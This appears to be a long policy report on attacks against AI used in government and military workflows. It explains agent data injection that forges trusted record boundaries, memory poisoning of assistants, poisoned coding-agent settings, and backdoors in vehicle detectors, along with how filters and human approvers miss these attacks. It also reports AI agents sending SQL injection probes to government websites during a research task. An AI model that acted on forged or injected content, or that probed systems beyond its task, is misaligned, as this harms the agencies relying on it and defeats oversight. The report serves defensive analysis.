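To reduce the risk, an agency can block known propaganda sites from its assistant's searches. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, and the sample is too small to show whether the list made the answers more accurate.

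## Manipulating automated government workflows

Workflow manipulation relies on software passing a model's output straight to the next task, before anyone has a chance to doubt it. An analyst who copies a planted accusation into a briefing at least has that chance.

### From application to payment

Suppose the trade ministry also gives grants to exporters and has automated most of the work. Software takes in each application and fetches records about the applicant. A language model summarises the case and gives it a risk score, which determines whether it goes to a specialist or into a fast queue. An official approves the payment, and an AI agent enters it in the finance system.

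| Step | What an outsider can influence | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The form and its attachments | The software files the case under the wrong company |
| Retrieval of records | Public registers, news articles, documents already on file | A false record supports the application |
| Summary and score | Any text the model reads | The summary omits a warning and the score is too low |
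| Routing | The score, and details such as the amount requested | A hostile application enters the fast queue |
| Human approval | The summary and reasons on the official's screen | The official approves a case that the file does not support |
| Action | Details the agent copies, such as an account number | The ministry pays the wrong people |

An outsider can write directly only to the first two steps, and can influence the later ones only through the output of those two. Each step passes on less information than it received. The application may run to 60 pages and the summary to half a page, while the routing software receives only a single number. By then, there may be no trace of which document made the number wrong. An official can still open the original file, but the ministry bought the system to spare officials that work.

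### False data without a command

The simplest way to corrupt such a chain is to put false information in a record that the model accepts as true, like the false ownership papers in the company register. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more technical attack that forges the parts of a record that an outsider should not be able to write.

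When an assistant fetches an email, it receives the sender's address from the mail system and a body written by the sender. Choi and colleagues call the address trusted data and the body untrusted data. Punctuation such as brackets and quotation marks shows the model where each part begins and ends. In agent data injection, the attacker writes a body containing what looks like the end of one email and the start of another, with a false sender. The model then reads the single email as two, and the second seems to come from a colleague.

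In instruction injection, the model treats the attacker's text as a command. Let *I* be the instructions in the context, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. A successful instruction injection then looks like this:

model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

A successful agent data injection looks like this:

model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

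The ≈ sign means the output is nearly the same in both cases. An instruction injection makes the agent do the attacker's task, while an agent data injection leaves it doing the user's task with information supplied by the attacker.

SQL injection requires exact punctuation, but an attack on a language model can work with less precise punctuation. Software normally marks quotation marks inside an email's body as ordinary text. Conventional programs treat them that way, but the models often did not. The forgery still worked on GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of attempts when the researchers replaced the quotation marks with dollar signs.

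The team demonstrated the attack on three commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one demonstration, a developer told the agent to apply a fix only if it came from the project's maintainer. A stranger had posted a comment, part of which was made to look like a separate comment from the maintainer, and the agent ran the stranger's command. In another, the agent had to review a proposed code change before accepting it. The description of the change included a forged record showing that the agent had already fetched the code and found it harmless, and the agent accepted the change without reading the real code. In the grant scheme, the equivalent would be an attachment containing a forged record of a completed sanctions check.

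### How often it worked, and why filters missed it

Choi and colleagues first gave six models 157 test cases with simple tasks, such as naming the author of the first comment. The attack succeeded in 31 to 43% of cases when the records were in JSON, a common data format, and in 33 to 100% when they were web pages. A complete and consistent fake record worked much better than scattered false fields, which succeeded in 12 to 20% of the JSON cases.

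They then tested GPT-5.2 as an agent in a simulated workplace with email, chat, file storage and banking. Agent data injections succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attempts, compared with 0.2% of 935 attempts for instruction injections.

Filters missed most of the attacks. One widely available filter, which looks for text that resembles an injected command, caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections. It caught none of the 108 data injections, because a forged record contains no command. A second kind of filter, which checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, missed 94 of the 108 data injections because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. The strictest defence tested tracks where every piece of data came from. It stopped all the attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

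The gap between 49.1% and 0.2% probably overstates the difference between the two attacks. The instruction injections came from an existing benchmark, so developers have had time to train against attacks of that kind, while the data injections were new. Human contestants in the Gray Swan competition, who could adapt their texts, got GPT-5, a related model, to carry out the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts, which is still far below the 49.1% for data injections.

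The attacker also has to know the format in which the agent receives its data. This is fairly easy to learn for a commercial product, because the attacker can run a copy and observe it. A system that a contractor built for one ministry would be harder to study from outside, though many such systems presumably use standard components.

### Stored documents and assistant memory

Injected text has to get into something the assistant will read again to outlast a single task, such as the collection of documents it searches (the retrieval store) or the memory where it saves facts and preferences about a user for later conversations. A planted document affects any official whose question matches it, while a planted memory affects only one official but can influence all of that person's later conversations.

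In the grant scheme, even a failed application could be useful to an attacker. The ministry might reject and file an application containing false claims about a rival company, and a year later the system might retrieve those claims from the ministry's own records. If the model receives only the retrieved passage, it may have no way to identify the source as a rejected applicant.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) shows that asking an assistant to summarise a web page can be enough to corrupt its memory. CoSnitch is a set of three flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The researchers published a web page with hidden instructions and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary but also saved the attacker's text to the user's permanent memory. The text was then part of every conversation until the user found the entry in the settings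 and deleted it. Changing the password or logging out did not remove it. In one demonstration, the planted memory described a known software flaw as harmless, which could help an intruder if a security analyst relied on the assistant.

The other two flaws let a single click on a prepared link run the attacker's prompt and send out data from connected accounts. Microsoft rated the set 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited them, but it says the memory change leaves no log entry that security software would flag, so an earlier attack could have gone unnoticed.

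A ministry would more likely use the enterprise product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which CoSnitch did not cover. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes hijacking that product's long-term memory too, and combining this with data theft so that the attacker keeps access across sessions.

Some businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants to advertise themselves. Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies, usually hidden behind a "Summarize with AI" button. The prompts told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft does not say how many succeeded, and the effect varied between assistants and over time. None of the companies was a hacking group or a scammer, but a supplier bidding for a government contract would have the same motive, and so would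 a state that owned the supplier.

### Corrupted tools and code packages

An attacker can also corrupt the software that an agent runs on or the packages it installs. Government offices are exposed to this because some of their staff write code with AI.

Google has described TeamPCP, also known as UNC6780, in more detail than any other group in this area. TeamPCP breaks into software developers' accounts and publishes altered versions of free code packages. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), its malware hides files in the project folders that AI coding assistants use, including settings files that push an assistant into running the attacker's scripts. Some of the malware's code also contains comments aimed at AI security scanners, as the Hades packages did.

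Automated checks may not catch the packages. The group steals access tokens from the servers that build software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that this lets it publish compromised versions that pass the trust checks used in AI coding. Google Cloud says that scanners that look for known malware also frequently miss malicious settings files, because these are often valid files.

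TeamPCP is a criminal group, and its attacks are not evidence of state activity. Google calls it "financially motivated", according to *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026), and it sells stolen credentials for AI tools to other criminals. Its best-known theft would have worked even if nobody at GitHub had used an AI assistant. A poisoned code editor extension collected a GitHub employee's access tokens, and the group copied about 3,800 of the company's private code repositories, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*.

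The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes a compromised version of the extension that added a login key to the user's computer, which would let the attacker connect remotely. A clean version later replaced it.

A state-linked group has used a similar method. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had broken into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. Google suspects that the group is North Korean (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). The attackers posed as recruiters, invited employees to fake video calls and persuaded them to run a script that would supposedly fix a technical problem. This gave the attackers access to the companies' internal code repositories. There they changed a settings file for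 Claude Code so that anyone who opened the project with the assistant would download a malicious program (Cornelißen, 2026, *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration*). *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a later Claude Code session downloaded the program.

The altered setting does nothing without Claude Code, so it passes the rough test for an attack on AI. If Google is right about the group, the case also reaches the third level of evidence, because an AI tool in real use took a different action. But the download happened automatically at startup, so the attackers probably did not have to deceive the model, and they had already broken in by ordinary means. The victims were private companies, though a ministry whose programmers use the same assistant could be attacked the same way.

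### When one agent relies on another

Large workflows may divide the work among several agents. In the grant scheme, one agent might read each application and fill in a form, and a second might calculate scores from the forms without seeing the applications. If the first agent writes "ownership checked: yes" because an attachment stated that ownership had been checked, the applicant's unverified claim becomes an official record. The second agent receives it from the ministry's own system and has little basis for questioning it.

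*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such problems spread. In cross-agent injection, a compromised agent puts instructions into messages that other agents read. In a cascading failure, one agent's error spreads through the system and does more damage than that agent could have done alone. The false line in the form would be a cascading failure, while the Morris II worm is closer to cross-agent injection.

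Choi and colleagues tested a defence in which one model extracts values from untrusted text and another, which never sees the text, chooses the actions. This stops injected commands from reaching the model that acts, but it does not stop false values, and 25% of the data injections still succeeded. A more elaborate version labels each value with its source so that the system can block risky uses. The attack success rate was still 23.1%, because the software dropped the labels when the first model extracted the values. The researchers judged this to be a bug and reported it. An agency that builds its own chain could easily lose the source of a claim in the same way, since a form with a box for "ownership checked" may have no box for who made that claim.

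An agent can also lose its rules without an attacker. When its context fills up, the software may replace the older part with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that the summary can leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then carries on without it. An outsider might help cause this by submitting a very long application, but could not easily predict what the summary would omit.

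### What the approver sees

A human approver who is supposed to catch such errors can judge only what appears on the screen. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues tested asked for permission before running commands, but the explanations they displayed were based on the forged data. A developer would therefore read that the maintainer had recommended the fix, or that the review had found no problem. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, asked for confirmation before clicking without showing which button it would click or why.

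A warning can also mislead the approver. The filter that checked whether actions fitted the user's request sent 14 of the 108 attacks to a human, but in 13 of those cases its stated reasons were unrelated to the forged data. An official could check the stated reason, find nothing wrong and approve the case, all while following the procedure correctly.

The approver may be misled even when every fact on the screen is true. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that helped users choose among three options. The supplier of one option could add text to its own entry, but could not change the listed facts or see anything about the user. The added text told the assistant to keep that option in focus, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. This attack injects instructions rather than false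 data, and the user still makes the final choice.

In three test environments, users chose the supplier's option more often by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points. All the users were simulated by language models, so the experiment does not measure how likely real officials would be to choose it. The supplier's option always met the user's basic requirements, though it was sometimes worse and more expensive than the others. Procurement officials often face a similar choice among bids that all meet the minimum requirements. The comparison they receive may then favor one bidder by giving its strengths too much space, without containing any false statement for them to find.

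### Twenty hostile applications

A hypothetical example shows what a change in routing can do. A foreign intelligence service sends 20 applications from front companies to the trade ministry's grant scheme. Without any manipulation, the model's risk score would give each one a 60% chance of human review. If *n* is the number of applications and *p* the chance of review, the expected number of reviews is

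*n* × *p* = 20 × 0.6 = 12

Now suppose that the front companies have false supporting records, which lower the chance of review to 5%. The expected number of reviews falls to 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 20 escape review is

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.95^20 ≈ 36%

At the original 60%, the chance of this was about one in 90 million. The officials would see fewer of the service's applications, even though the service has not tampered with the approval step or corrupted an official.

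The 36% chance matters most if finding one hostile application would lead the ministry to the others, for instance because the companies share an address. If reviewers recognise a hostile application only half the time they check one, the chance that they catch none of the 20 rises to 0.975^20, or about 60%.

The applications may not be independent. If all 20 rely on the same false entry in the company register, the system may accept the entry every time or question it every time. In the extreme case, the 5% chance of review applies to the whole batch, and all 20 escape review with a probability of 95%. The expected number of reviews is still 1, so a ministry that watched only this average would miss the difference. Relying on one entry is also risky for the attacker, because a clerk who corrects it exposes the whole batch.

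### Contracts, alerts, visas and public comments

Some of these workflows exist, including San José's system for contractors' submissions and the AI tools that some American states use for bids and security alerts. The grant scheme and the visa and public-comment systems below are hypothetical. The experiments described here ran on commercial agents and simulated offices, so a state campaign against a government workflow is plausible but not yet documented.

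In procurement, the attacker can promote one bid or damage another. A forged note in a bidder's file might make it appear that the ministry had already checked the bidder's ownership. The attacker has less to gain from manipulating a system like San José's, which mainly looks for missing documents, than one that ranks bids. Still, if the attacker can make such a system report that a rival's submission is incomplete, the rival may miss a deadline while correcting the error.

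An attacker has a simpler aim in security triage, because an alert only has to look unimportant for a few hours. An intruder can often influence text that ends up in logs, such as the name of a file or an account, and could use it to forge a record that an analyst had already examined and closed the alert. The model would be right to give the alert a low priority if that record were true. An analyst may never see the alert, so this workflow is more exposed than one where a person must sign off on every result.

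A visa system resembles the grant scheme, but an attack on it does a different kind of damage. A state that wants to get an agent into the country needs only one of 20 applications to pass. It can also issue genuine documents containing false information, such as an employment record from a state-owned company. A filter that looks for commands or forged punctuation won't detect this, and checking the information would mean asking the government that invented it.

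An attacker can distort automated analysis of public comments by making one submission count as many. Suppose a ministry invites comments on a rule about foreign ownership of ports and has a model group them by opinion. One submission with forged boundaries inside it might count as 50 submissions from 50 people. When Choi and colleagues protected data with random labels, they found that false items in a list were the hardest to stop. The agent added up the whole list, including items with the wrong label. A conventional program that counts the files before the model reads them would detect that 50 opinions had come from one file, but not that one author had sent 50 separate submissions under different names, an older tactic that works even if neither the author nor the ministry uses AI.

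## Risks to military and intelligence systems

Armed forces can block most of the unsolicited mail that a trade ministry has to read, and they keep their most secret work on networks with no connection to the internet. But they also point cameras, radars and radio receivers at an opponent, who can strongly influence what those sensors record and may be able to mislead a military model by, for example, repainting a truck.

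Armed forces also depend on contractors and on outside data and models. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that developers of military image recognition are turning to public datasets and ready-made models because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible. Unknown people may therefore have made parts of a system that later runs in a secure facility.

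### Poisoned models and deceived sensors

Military writing often conflates data poisoning with sensor deception. Poisoning corrupts a model during training, while sensor deception uses decoys or altered objects to change the model's input without changing the model itself. For example, a model trained on clean data can still misclassify an inflatable tank as a real one.

Hershkovitz's chapter on defence systems confuses data poisoning with attacks that fool an unpoisoned model. It describes a small sticker that made image-recognition models read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and presents the sticker as a trigger activating "latent poisoning". But nobody had poisoned the models in the study it cites, by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes a similar experiment that did involve poisoning. Researchers trained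 a model to react to a yellow square, and it then misread a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

A poisoned model usually has to be replaced, but if a decoy fooled a sound model, observing the object again from another angle or with another sensor may be enough to correct the error.

*SAIPAS* (2025) measured sensor deception in simulated radar images. The simulated attacker used corner reflectors, metal shapes that bounce radar waves straight back, to make target-recognition software misidentify targets. Carefully chosen arrangements fooled the software 69.1% of the time on average, compared with 7.4% for random ones. The rate rose to 99.2% when the attacker knew the radar's viewing angles in advance, and fell to 37.0% when the attacker had only a few sample views. The paper leaves better attacks on unfamiliar models to future work.

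An inflatable tank is not an attack on AI by the rough test that excluded GTG-1002, because it would also fool a pilot. The reflectors are much closer to an attack on AI. Random reflectors had little effect, so most of the effect came from arranging them to fool the model.

Sensor deception becomes data poisoning if the victim later trains a model on the recordings. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that recognises how a radio signal encodes its data, which can help identify the transmitter. The attacker transmits the poisoned signals and does not need to edit any files. The backdoor worked in over 92% of attempts, with signals from about a sixth as strong as the background noise to ten times as strong, and the model kept its accuracy on ordinary signals. A real attacker would have to transmit while the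 victim was collecting training data.

### A vehicle detector trained on mislabelled pictures

If an army trains a model to find vehicles in drone footage, an attacker can poison it most directly by changing both the training images and their labels. Someone at the labelling contractor could do this, as could anyone able to alter a public dataset before the contractor downloads it. An attacker who wants a backdoor must also put the trigger on real vehicles later.

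Liezenga and colleagues tried this on 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small patch into some of the training pictures and relabelled the vehicles in them as military trucks. They then counted how often the trained model mistook other vehicles for military trucks when the patch was in view. The table gives their results for the YOLOv10 detector at nine patch sizes. The F1 score accounts for both missed and wrong identifications, and a perfect model would score 100%.

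| Training pictures poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 94.9% |
| 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

The highest rate in the study was 52.2%, for an older detector with 40% of its pictures poisoned. Its score on clean pictures fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, a drop that any competent test would reveal.

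These amounts of poison are far larger than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in a language model. The patch itself may also have had little effect. In many cases the models mistook unpatched vehicles for trucks about as frequently as patched ones, so they seem to have learned from the wrong labels in general. The study is stronger evidence that wrong labels damage a detector than that an enemy can hide a backdoor in one.

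The same method had done better on everyday pictures, reaching 48.5% and 75.7% on two standard collections with 30% poisoned. The military collection was small and mostly showed views from the ground, and the researchers added the patches digitally, so the results may not carry over to a drone filming a painted vehicle from above. *DETOUR* (2026) comes closer to field conditions, with a backdoor whose trigger an attacker can print, place anywhere in the scene and show at different distances. It concerns object detection in general, and how well it would work on tanks is unknown.

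A person could catch the poisoning first by looking at the labels. If 20% of them are wrong, the chance that a random check of 20 pictures finds no error is

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%

The check depends on someone inspecting the data, and Liezenga and colleagues assume that nobody inspects a large public dataset in full. It would also fail against a clean-label attack, which subtly alters the pictures but leaves the labels correct. Such attacks exist for models that classify a whole picture, and the researchers expect much greater risks if someone adapts them to detectors.

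The TNO team's own tool can help with the search by looking for patches that seem out of place in a picture. Given one poisoned and one clean military picture, it would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time when the patch is 25 pixels wide, compared with 50% for guessing. It barely beat guessing on patches 10 pixels wide, the size used for the 39.4% result in the table.

The last chance to catch a poisoned model's errors comes when it is in use. An operator who sees a tank labelled "truck" can correct the label, but if the model misses the tank altogether, nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Hershkovitz thinks satellites make this worse because nobody can easily check what is on the ground, and warns that a poisoned satellite classifier could run unnoticed for months. That is plausible where no one looks at the images. But the memorandum goes too far in claiming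 that human observers and other sensors cannot check the results, since analysts can often compare a suspicious image with one from another satellite or a drone.

### Planted reports in an intelligence summary

Planting false open-source reports takes far less access. Suppose a defence ministry uses a language model to summarise several thousand foreign news items and social media posts a day about a disputed border. The attacker only has to guess which sources the ministry collects and post there. Ten of the attacker's accounts report a tank brigade on a certain road, and one attaches a satellite picture. The summary then includes a brigade "reported by several sources", and a commander may move troops to face it.

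These posts could fool an analyst working without AI, but an AI summary removes clues to the deception. Someone reading the ten posts might notice that the accounts all appeared in the same week or made the same spelling mistake, but a half-page summary is unlikely to preserve either detail. The best time to catch the deception is therefore before the analyst passes the summary on, while the original posts are still easy to check.

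*GDD* (2026) warns that fake satellite imagery can now pass visual inspection by people and mislead automated systems. A forger can generate a whole scene, or paste, copy or paint a few vehicles into a real one. The paper provides 18,410 real and fake images for testing detectors, partly because researchers had not systematically tried recent detection methods on such imagery. Because closer inspection may not expose a fake, a ministry that doubts a satellite picture of a road would do better to order its own picture.

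A human check is also weaker than it seems if the analyst and the model have read the same things. Hershkovitz points out that both may rely on Wikipedia, scientific collections and other shared sources, and so may reason "from the same corrupted base". An analyst who looks up the brigade online and finds the planted story again has not confirmed it.

The posts could also contain hidden instructions, as a report on generative AI in the US military from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school warns. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a similar case in computer security, where an AI tool summarised logs that an intruder had partly written. Whether the attack worked depended on what the tool retrieved, the wording of its prompt and of the attacker's text, and which model read it.

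No public case shows that an intelligence service's summariser fell for planted reports, from the Pravda network or anyone else.

### A staff assistant on a defence network

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is an example of an assistant that reads outside documents on a defence network. An attacker can plant text in a supplier's quote or a web page that the assistant reads, without needing an account on the platform. The likely effects are a slanted summary or, if the assistant can contact an outside server, a leak of sensitive but unclassified files.

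GenAI.mil is still growing. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports an official's estimate that 500,000 of the platform's 1.7 million users rely on it almost every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher count from another senior official. The two counts can't both describe the same period. The first official may have used an old number, since 1.7 million was also the figure for the end of August.

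The Pentagon does put these tools through security checks. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that preparing ChatGPT Mil took about six months and produced a system separate from the commercial one. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment in which a model will run, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. The officials quoted did not say whether the tests included documents with hidden instructions. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, the newer tools also have accreditation at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon standard for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified data. Such accreditation mainly concerns protecting the data on the servers and does not guarantee that a model will ignore a command in a supplier's PDF.

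BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports complaints from some service members that GenAI.mil draws on stored Google search results by default, which could corrupt its answers.

An officer could catch a slanted summary by checking it against the quote, although hidden text would not show on the page. A leak is harder to catch unless someone must approve each outgoing message or the network blocks unknown addresses. Foreign Policy In Focus, a commentary site critical of the programme, argues that some of the millions of users will grow careless as the tool becomes routine. That seems plausible, and busy staff will probably keep using the assistant but stop opening the originals.

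Officers have warned publicly about these attacks since at least November 2025, when Sternstein collected their views for Defense News in *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos*. Liav Caspi, who served in Israel's cyberwarfare unit, compared a chatbot compromised by prompt injection to "having a spy in your ranks". Caspi co-founded a security company that had found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, so his opinion is informed, but he also has a product to sell.

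The article's other evidence is less relevant to attacks on military AI. In an exercise with the Virginia National Guard in September 2025, AI was the attacker rather than the target, and it defeated the human defenders even though they could watch everything it did. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of the Army contractor Ask Sage, said that China had attacked the company many times and that the company had stopped every attempt, but he did not say that any of these attacks targeted its AI. The officers described what they expected to happen, and none reported a prompt injection against a military assistant.

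### SABER and testing in the field

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme to attack battlefield AI before an enemy does. According to *SABER*, the programme's public description, nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks "remain largely unknown". DARPA has some reason to stress how little anyone knows, since it is asking for money to study the danger. But its claim is more modest than much of the writing on the subject, and it fits the published experiments.

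Attacks are much easier in the laboratory. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. The TNO team could choose what share of the pictures to poison. An enemy would have less access, would get only one attempt at some targets, and would have to contend with mud and bad light.

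DARPA's SABER program is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, for autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names a ground vehicle with cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The team's job is harder because it has to consider several sensors together, and a printed patch that fools a camera may do nothing to a laser scanner. DARPA also plans to give the attackers different amounts of information, to learn how much their success depends on inside knowledge.

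The team can combine AI attacks with ordinary hacking and physical objects. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer in charge, told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might use such methods together. The public descriptions state these aims but give no success rates yet.

### How far isolation protects

The case for isolated networks is strong against theft. An outsider cannot email an assistant on a secret network. If hidden instructions get in anyway, there is no obvious way to send a stolen file out, because EchoLeak and ReLeak both needed a connection to an outside server. Liezenga and colleagues also assume that military security would stop an enemy from tampering with images inside a working system, so they studied patches that an enemy could attach to a tank.

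Ask Sage applies the same idea on a smaller scale by separating Army data from users' prompts and outside sources and limiting what each model can reach. Caspi told Defense News that a model compromised by prompt injection there would resemble an insider locked in one room, unable to carry anything out. But the model could still give false answers to officers who consult it.

The main weakness of relying on network isolation is that an attack can do harm by giving users wrong answers, without sending any data out. The material that causes those answers enters during normal work, when analysts import foreign news reports, sensors record what the enemy shows them, and contractors deliver models and updates. Hershkovitz notes that defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, so an adversary can influence a classified system without breaking into a classified network. A Pentagon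 official quoted by Harper said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes.

Isolation makes even this kind of attack harder. The attacker cannot see whether a planted document worked or when anyone retrieved it, and may have to test the attack on a commercial model that behaves differently from the military version. Isolation can also delay repairs. Microsoft fixed Copilot for all its customers on its own servers, but a copy on an isolated network probably has to wait for someone to test the fix and transfer it.

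*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October 2026 plan to use AI to help classify documents and handle sensitive material. If a model helps decide how secret a document is, text planted in the document might cause it to choose too low a level. The file could then move to a less protected network by the proper procedure. Nobody is known to have tried this, and a person reviewing each change of level could stop it.

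### The wartime record

No wartime use of AI poisoning had been publicly documented by early December 2026, and none of Hershkovitz's four main cases comes from a war. The closest case is GuardBreaker, a decoy request that a Russia-aligned group put in malware aimed at a Ukrainian target. It was an attempted prompt injection rather than poisoning.

Secrecy makes the lack of public reports hard to interpret. An army that found a poisoned targeting model would not want to tell the enemy that the attack had worked, or which system the army used. The enemy would also keep quiet, to avoid prompting the army to replace the model. It is also possible that neither side knows what happened. Hershkovitz describes poisoned supply and maintenance forecasts that slowly waste spare parts and working hours, with effects that look like the ordinary decline of an ageing model.

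Some details of cyberattacks still become public during wartime. Ukraine's computer emergency response team has published details of Russian malware throughout much of the war, because other defenders need them to protect their own computers. A government would have less reason to publish details of a poisoned military model, since few outsiders would be running the same one.

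## Attribution and the choice between AI attacks and ordinary hacking

An agency that finds a hidden instruction or a poisoned document still has to work out who planted it. This is usually harder than tracing a break-in, so these attacks should appeal to a state that wants to avoid blame. But in 2026 states were still getting into government mailboxes by ordinary hacking, so they may have little reason to use AI attacks instead.

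### How investigators link an operation to a state

Investigators often begin with infrastructure, meaning the servers, web domains and accounts behind an operation. If the same rented server turns up in two break-ins, one group probably did both. They also compare code, and a program that only one group uses is strong evidence, as in the GuardBreaker case. The choice of targets suggests who would want the stolen material. Operators who type commands from nine to six Moscow time and stop on Russian public holidays probably live in Russia, but they may be criminals rather than government hackers.

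Each of these clues can mislead. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that cloud providers reassign internet addresses, so one that attackers used in October may belong to a harmless business by December. Attackers also change the label that their software sends to a website, using reassuring words such as "authorized". An AI agent can work all night, so the hours when an attack takes place are less informative.

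Investigators therefore combine clues, and Bayes' rule describes how much each one should count:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if the group did it ÷ chance if someone else did)

In an invented example, an investigator gives a certain group a 20% chance of being responsible, which is odds of 1 to 4. The investigator then finds that the malware contains a private program that is 40 times as likely to appear if this group did it as if it did not. The odds rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%. The investigator can multiply in further clues this way only if they are independent. Tools and working hours may not be, because a rival who copies a group's tools can easily copy its working hours too.

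Governments can also use intercepted messages and informants to attribute an attack, but they seldom publish this evidence. Outsiders usually have to judge the attribution by the agencies' record and stated confidence.

### What a planted sentence leaves behind

An intruder has to connect to the victim's network, run programs there and usually come back, whereas a spy who emails hidden white text to the trade ministry sends one message from a throwaway account. The ministry may have a perfect copy of the message, but anyone could have written a line telling an assistant to rank one bid first. The ratio in the formula above is close to 1 for such a line, so the investigator's 20% estimate hardly changes. Spelling mistakes used to give away an author's native language, but a language model can now write the text without them.

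The best lead is where the stolen data goes. EchoLeak and ReLeak both needed an outside server to receive the files, and investigators can trace a server in the usual way. An attack that only changes a ranking or a risk score sends nothing out, so it leaves no such lead. The ministry could then only ask who benefits, and for a port contract that might include several governments and every rival bidder.

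Poisoned training data is even harder to trace. A model keeps no record of what it learned from each page, and the account that posted the page may be years old or gone. Investigators can also infer little from who was targeted, because the same poisoned data reaches everyone who uses the model. Large operations are easier to trace because someone has to host and pay for them. The French agency VIGINUM could trace the Pravda network to a company in Crimea because the network ran dozens of websites. An attacker who posted 250 comments on other people's websites would leave much less evidence.

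### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026 investigators also had to consider that no one may have intended the attack. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the research lab Transluce, traced failed hacking attempts to AI agents that were apparently just looking up public statistics.

On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. One request contained a basic SQL injection, with "1 OR 1=1" entered where the site expected a state's number. Because 1 always equals 1, a poorly secured database might have returned the records of every state. In the preceding 40 seconds, the agents had tried other odd values, such as −1 and 999.

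The researchers found that the requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of test questions from Google. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to pupils who reported racial bullying in 2017–18. The agents were requesting data on that topic for the same year and the same four states. More than 10,000 requests also had a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used the settings needed for this question.

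The match with the test question is good evidence of purpose, since a spy has no obvious reason to research school counsellors in Georgia, but it does not identify the developer, because anyone can use the test. The tag points to OpenAI, but whoever sends a request can write any tag.

Attribution is less certain in the Canadian case. On 28 May and 9 June, Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, 13 of which contained attack code. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble activity they do attribute to the company. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) applies that caution to the American attempt too, but Cable and colleagues apply it only to the Canadian one. Canada saw no indication that its systems had been compromised,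 according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), and the US department found no effect on its services.

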